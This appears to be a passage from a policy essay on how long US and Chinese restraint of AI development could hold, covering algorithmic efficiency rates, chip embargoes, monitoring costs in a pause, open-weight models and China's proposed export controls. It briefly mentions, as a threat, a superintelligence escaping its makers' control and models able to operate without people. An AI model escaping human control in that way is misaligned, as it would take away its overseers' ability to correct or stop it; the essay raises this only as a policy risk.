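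Part of the measured progress may also depend on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with an older design. For models trained on about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the newer methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about eight. The saving grows with scale, and most of it comes from two changes, the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI puts the result at about 2.2-fold a year for training runs of 10²³ FLOP, but notes that this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, since the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the usual assumption, that gains are the same at every scale, as a weakness of current data.

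If this explanation is right, a ceiling on training would slow the progress that threatens it. But it would not protect the enforcers from small projects, because sixteen H100s could perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP in three months, which is enough to get much of the benefit.

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is towards the low end. Pooling four sources, he estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. His preferred source, which measures the computation used to run models rather than train them, found that the amount needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. He notes that existing estimates still disagree by an order of magnitude.

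The table shows how soon sixteen H100s could do in 90 days what would take them five years now. It includes the sixfold central estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests.

| Source | Yearly reduction | Time until 90 days is enough |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 3.8 years |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 3.3 years |
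| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI, the essay's best guess | 10-fold | 1.3 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 9 months |

The slower rates are probably the better guide if the leaders have stopped, and the faster ones if they carry on. But averages can hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress at once. Enforcers might get little warning of another such invention.

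### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | |
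| Training limits | | Distributed training; failed research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new ways of building AI |
| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people |
| Politics | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

Most of the reversible losses are political. A government unwilling to threaten anyone this year could change its mind next year, but by then there might be few targets left to threaten. Everything in the last column is knowledge or software, which no government can take back once people have copied it.

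Hardware falls in between. Enforcement depends on how many chips are untracked, whether smuggled, stockpiled or held in closed military data centres. Barnett expects new production to be much easier to watch, because few factories make AI chips and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. He suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting computing power in large data centres. That would help the United States and China, since they could end a rental far more easily than find and seize a chip.

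Old chips wear out, so an embargo should gradually shrink a country's stock, but better algorithms reduce the computation each capability requires. Suppose a country under embargo loses half its chips in three years while the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The country then has half the hardware but needs only a twenty-seventh of the computation, so relative to what that capability requires, it has more than thirteen times as much computing power as when the embargo began.

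For this reason Barnett thinks restraint could not last more than a few months without some limits on research. A government might notice if many leading researchers disappeared to join a rival's secret programme, but tracking researchers would help much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research accelerated by itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. If this happened in a country that already had capable models and a fair number of chips, refusing to sell it more chips would not stop the acceleration. An embargo would still hold the country back somewhat, because its chips would limit how many automated researchers it could run at once.

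Training across many separate sites would also make large data centres a less reliable sign of a forbidden project. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this kind of training. Barnett considers its effect on detection difficult but not impossible to reverse, because governments could set stricter limits on the hardware they leave unmonitored, though this would require more intrusive inspection.

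Barnett's last group of changes is geopolitical. He assumes that the United States and China could each bring its allies into an agreement. That would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI or if fewer countries sided clearly with either power. A war between the United States and China would end even basic diplomacy between them.

He concedes that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, and he concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable for changes that cannot be undone, but it makes the warning hard to test. Governments could be told every year that time was running out and have no way to tell whether it already had. Some of the measures he recommends, such as tracking chips, would be useful under almost any policy, so governments could adopt them without settling that question.

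### A pause in which the chips keep coming

Hardware growth would put a second time limit on a halt. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but data centres keep expanding and computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a follower that cheated would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years it would need less than six months, although the capability gap had not changed.

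The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond, and needs more monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while with double the cost the agreement never makes sense. Gan presents the numbers as illustrative because they rest on assumed values for what each country wants.

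The model does not include third countries, but its logic applies to them. In countries that joined the pause, the stock of chips for permitted uses would keep growing, and each addition would shorten the time between a decision to cheat and a dangerous result. A chip embargo would stop that time from shrinking in a country that refused to join. Two powers that wanted a pause to last for decades would have to limit the number of chips in the world as well as their use, or keep improving their inspections.

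### Models that nobody can recall

A country under embargo could still run open-weight models on the chips it has. Nobody can recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards, so the United States and China would have to stop a dangerous model before its release, and they might have only months to decide.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October. The British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private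 ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. That would still raise the four-month figure to only about eight months.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Japan relies on them, as do the six countries that CNAS counted. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped to fund, is built on a DeepSeek model. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, later projects of this kind would have to start from older or weaker ones. Beijing's agreement to stop publication would limit AI in third countries more than pressure on a dozen small governments, most of which could not train a comparable model anyway.

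China has not settled its policy on overseas access to its best AI models. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The same month, Xi called for both open source and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees this as a familiar pairing of development and security, with the balance between them still undecided.

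In October China's government proposed export controls on advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft's criteria include training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services online. The comment period ran until 15 November. Companies were already becoming more careful that month. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba withheld the parameters of its newest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI made their models less capable of cyberattacks before releasing them.

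China is thus considering, for its own reasons, restricting the supply of its AI models, which would be one of the most useful things it could do for joint enforcement. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson says that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. That motive only partly matches the aims of joint enforcement, because China might still share a strategic asset with a friendly state. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply but is not yet doing so. Chinese restrictions would also achieve little if American or French companies supplied equally capable models instead.

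### A frontier that moves away

Better algorithms make a given capability cheaper, but the leading developers keep spending more. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), and about fivefold according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These runs take place in a few very large data centres, which satellites can see.

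Suppose the leaders' computation grows fivefold a year, better methods cut the computation needed to match a given model to a third each year, and a country under embargo keeps the same chips. After three years, the country can use those chips to match models that once took 27 times as much computation. The leaders have the same methods and 125 times as much computation as they started with, so the country has fallen much further behind them even though it has become far more capable.

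Whether that makes it safe depends on the threat. If the two powers fear losing a military or economic contest, the growing gap protects them. A country with few chips could also run only a few copies of its AI, however good each copy was. But some systems would be dangerous even if much better ones existed elsewhere. A model that could guide terrorists through making a new pathogen would be dangerous even if it were five years out of date. Scher and colleagues consider a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control to be another such case.

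A lead can also help with some of these dangers if the leading countries use it to prepare. They could find and fix software weaknesses before a country three years behind had AI able to exploit them. Scher and colleagues doubt this would always work, because some attacks are much cheaper than the defence against them, and protecting every hospital and power grid may take defenders longer than it takes attackers to obtain the tools.

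How long coercion remained useful would therefore depend partly on which countries the agreement limited. If the limits applied only to other countries, American and Chinese laboratories would stay far ahead, but their discoveries would keep reducing the number of chips that everyone else needed to build dangerous AI. Refusing to sell chips would keep other countries behind long after it had stopped preventing them from building dangerous AI. If the limits applied to all countries, and the restrictions on research held, the number of chips needed would fall more slowly. But the leaders would no longer be pulling ahead, so a country that evaded the embargo could eventually catch up.
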